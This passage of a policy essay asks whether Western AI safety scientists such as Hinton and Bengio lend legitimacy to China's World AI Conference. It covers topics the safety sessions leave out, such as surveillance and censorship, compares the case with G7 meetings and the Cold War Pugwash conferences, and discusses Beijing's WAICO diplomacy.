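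However, nobody banned Hinton's warning. Yicai, which published the report by Jin and Qian, belongs to a state-owned media group. Sixth Tone, another state-owned outlet, printed the tiger comparison, as did China Daily in its article about prizewinners. Colville might answer that these outlets were writing in English and so still addressing foreigners, but Pandaily reported that the comparison also spread widely on Chinese social media. Hinton seems to have reached the Chinese public, even though the newspaper that sets out the Party's line ignored his main message.

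### What the safety sessions leave out

Concordia AI described the three flagship sessions of 2025 in detail but did not list surveillance, censorship or military AI among their subjects. Military AI did come up briefly, when Schmidt asked whether AI should control weapons and Hinton said governments would not cooperate on lethal ones. Speakers also discussed privacy in 2023 and 2024, mostly in connection with companies leaking data. Nobody has published a full record of the more than 100 side forums in 2025, so a speaker may have raised surveillance or censorship there. Still, a foreign guest who criticised Chinese surveillance from a stage in Shanghai would probably have made the news.

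Colville's example of an omission is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test report. The laboratory tested Chinese and Western models for the same dangers but did not treat politically sensitive output as one of them. Jack Clark of Anthropic took the report as a sign that China cares about the same safety risks as the West. But China's internet regulator requires companies to test a generative model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, some of which only the Communist Party would regard as risks. Colville asked a DeepSeek model five times to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. It repeated the Party line three times and twice gave a fairly neutral answer, which the regulator would count as unsafe.

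WAIC's safety sessions cover the first and third of Bengio's three kinds of catastrophic risk, as misuse and loss of control, but largely avoid the second, the concentration of power. One example would be a government using AI to watch and control its citizens. The Shanghai laboratory's Framework defines misuse as the work of malicious outsiders, so it doesn't cover misuse by the state. This omission matters in China. After walking around outside the halls in 2026, the American podcaster Nathan Labenz called the country the "most thoroughly observed place he has ever been" in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

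The Chinese hosts are only partly to blame for the gap. Western developers' safety frameworks also concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and contain little about governments that spy on their own people. A narrow agenda also makes the meetings possible, because Chinese scientists could not safely join a discussion of AI in Xinjiang, and a dialogue that required one would soon have no Chinese members.

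This is a good defence for a scientist who speaks only about his own subject, but a weaker one for a scientist who tells reporters that China handles AI governance better than the West, because that judgement also covers the subjects nobody discussed.

### What participants say in defence

No Western speaker seems to have published a reply to the charge that attending lends the conference legitimacy, perhaps because nobody had made that charge in print. People who defend contact with China are usually answering critics who think cooperation is naive. Alvin Wang Graylin did so after WAIC 2026, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues. He set out the sceptics' view that Beijing gives up little by making its offers, and that working with China on safety could legitimise its controls on content. He thought the sceptics were "right about motive but wrong about consequence". He judged an arrangement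 by whether it improves on the status quo and gives the two sides something new to verify.

Graylin was writing about deals between governments, but his standard is useful for conferences too. A keynote scores poorly because it contains nothing to check, while a shared set of tests for AI models would do well.

Labenz offered a different defence in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026). He wanted to answer what he called the "but China" endpoint, apparently the point at which Americans stop discussing caution because they assume China won't be careful. Visitors can test that assumption by talking to Chinese researchers and company leaders. He began by admitting that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, which counts against his case. He paid his own way and accepted only about six meals, so his hosts had little influence over him. But he promised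 not to identify the people he met, so listeners can't judge how well placed they were.

The claim that WAIC offers unique access is partly true. Hinton met a Politburo member and a vice minister there, which scientists can rarely do at Western conferences. Chinese safety researchers are much easier to meet elsewhere. Zhang Ya-Qin and Brian Tse shared a panel with Chris Meserole, a European Commission adviser and an executive from the messaging service Signal, according to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*. Chinese signatories of the Shanghai Consensus also travelled to London and Singapore in 2026. In July 2026, CAICT launched an international initiative on testing AI models at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to Brookings. Western researchers who wanted to work with Chinese testers could meet them there without appearing on stage in Shanghai.

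Another defence of attending is that if the researchers most worried about AI refused to come, WAIC could still fill its stage with less worried laureates, such as Sutton. This too is a reconstruction, because Graylin's warning about absence concerned governments that ignore WAICO. The 2026 conference was a partial test, since Hinton and Russell were apparently absent and Sutton contributed. Xi's speech kept loss of control on the agenda, but no foreign scientist's warning got the attention in China that Hinton's had received a year earlier.

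### The same charge elsewhere

Other conferences also gain prestige from their guests. In June 2026, France seated AI executives with the G7 leaders, which Brookings described as "placing market leaders alongside conventional state power". This raised the companies' standing and made the French government's meeting look important to the future of AI. The leaders' declarations did not mention a safety framework, updated by officials in May, under which AI companies report on how they manage risks.

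Two weeks later Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together national leaders and company executives. Its members include Jack Clark of Anthropic and the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. Human rights groups accuse Kagame's government of jailing and intimidating its opponents, so anyone who thinks Hinton should have stayed away from Shanghai should probably object to the commission too.

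Company sponsorship raises a similar problem. A policy executive from Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services, moderated the panel on which Tse and Meserole appeared. Amazon benefits from appearing to take part in responsible discussion of AI, whatever the panellists say.

Journalists and campaigners can attack a G7 summit in the French press the next morning. But WAIC screens the foreign reporters who attend, and Chinese critics of their government's use of AI can't respond from another stage at the conference. The charge that attendance lends legitimacy is therefore more serious for Shanghai, though it also applies to other events.

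Scientists faced the same accusation in the Cold War. At the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons. Some American politicians saw the meetings as a channel for Soviet propaganda, and the Soviet delegates attended with their government's approval. Many historians still credit the conferences with helping to prepare arms control treaties. The Soviet delegates could carry technical arguments back to leaders who had their own reasons to want a treaty. The Chinese scientists at IDAIS may be able to do the same, but Beijing has not yet shown that it wants binding limits on AI.

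### Does the form of attendance matter?

A guest's choices affect how much the hosts gain and how much control the guest keeps over the message.

| Form | What the hosts gain | What the guest gains | Who controls the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in person | A famous name and photographs | A Chinese audience and a chance to meet officials | The press, unless the speaker publishes the text |
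| Speech by video | The name | The audience, without the meetings | The press, unless the speaker publishes the text |
| Private meeting with an official | A photograph and a readout | A chance to persuade someone with power | The official's staff |
| Closed workshop | Contacts and a little publicity | Franker discussion | The participants, who usually publish little |
| Independent statement | Some credit as the host city | Exact wording | The signatories |
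| Host's communiqué | An appearance of agreement | Very little | The hosts |

Speaking by video is a poor compromise for someone worried about lending the conference legitimacy. When Bengio spoke remotely in 2026, he gave up the chance to talk to officials, and although the hosts had no photographs of him there, they still had him as a speaker.

Private meetings are the riskiest form of attendance and may also be the most valuable. The Shanghai Municipal Government's account of Hinton's meeting with Chen Jining, for example, includes the guests' praise but does not name any dangers of AI. Guests can reduce this risk by publishing their own accounts of what they said, but Hinton apparently did so only in general terms.

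An independent statement gives the guests the most control, though fewer people read it. People's Daily could not soften the Shanghai Consensus, because the scientists published it themselves in both languages. Speakers could get some of the same protection by posting the full text of their speeches the same day. A rough text of Hinton's lecture is public, so anyone can compare it with the official paraphrase. Readers have little more than the Harmony column to tell them what Bengio said about public goods in Shanghai in 2025.

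### Whose recognition does Beijing want?

The charge assumes that the Chinese government values the approval of Western scientists. WAICO, whose founders include no major Western democracy, is evidence that Beijing cares more about developing countries. In his 2026 speech, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Xi objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns, a complaint about American restrictions on technology. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina wrote that Beijing was openly trying to recruit friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest". She added that policymakers in Washington might dismiss Xi's language, but they were not his audience.

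Colville, by then at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that receives money from Australia's defence department, thought the weakness of WAICO's members was useful to China. In ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* he described WAIC as a shopfront and WAICO as an unequal club in which China sets the agenda. A government that wants this has little need for Geoffrey Hinton and would gain more from António Guterres, who attended in 2026. A Chinese commentary translated that summer by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, supports this. It cites Guterres and the UN's scientific panel on the dangers of AI, then accuses "certain countries" of using governance to protect their competitive advantage.

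But signing up to WAICO is weak evidence of loyalty to China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply of chips and AI, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had not been especially successful. She wanted to see a broader range of countries join WAICO before concluding that it was gaining ground.

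Western researchers may also still help Beijing persuade other countries to adopt its models. Xiaomeng Lu thought Beijing's need to show foreigners that it shares their concerns was greatest in the markets where it hopes to see its models adopted. As an example of the audience, she cited the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who signed a call for AI red lines in 2025. Beijing already has some of their approval. Paul Triolo, writing in Graylin's collection, recalled a leading safety researcher joking at the 2026 conference that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". A minister in Jakarta or Brasília deciding whether to build on Chinese models might find that more reassuring than anything in WAICO's founding agreement.
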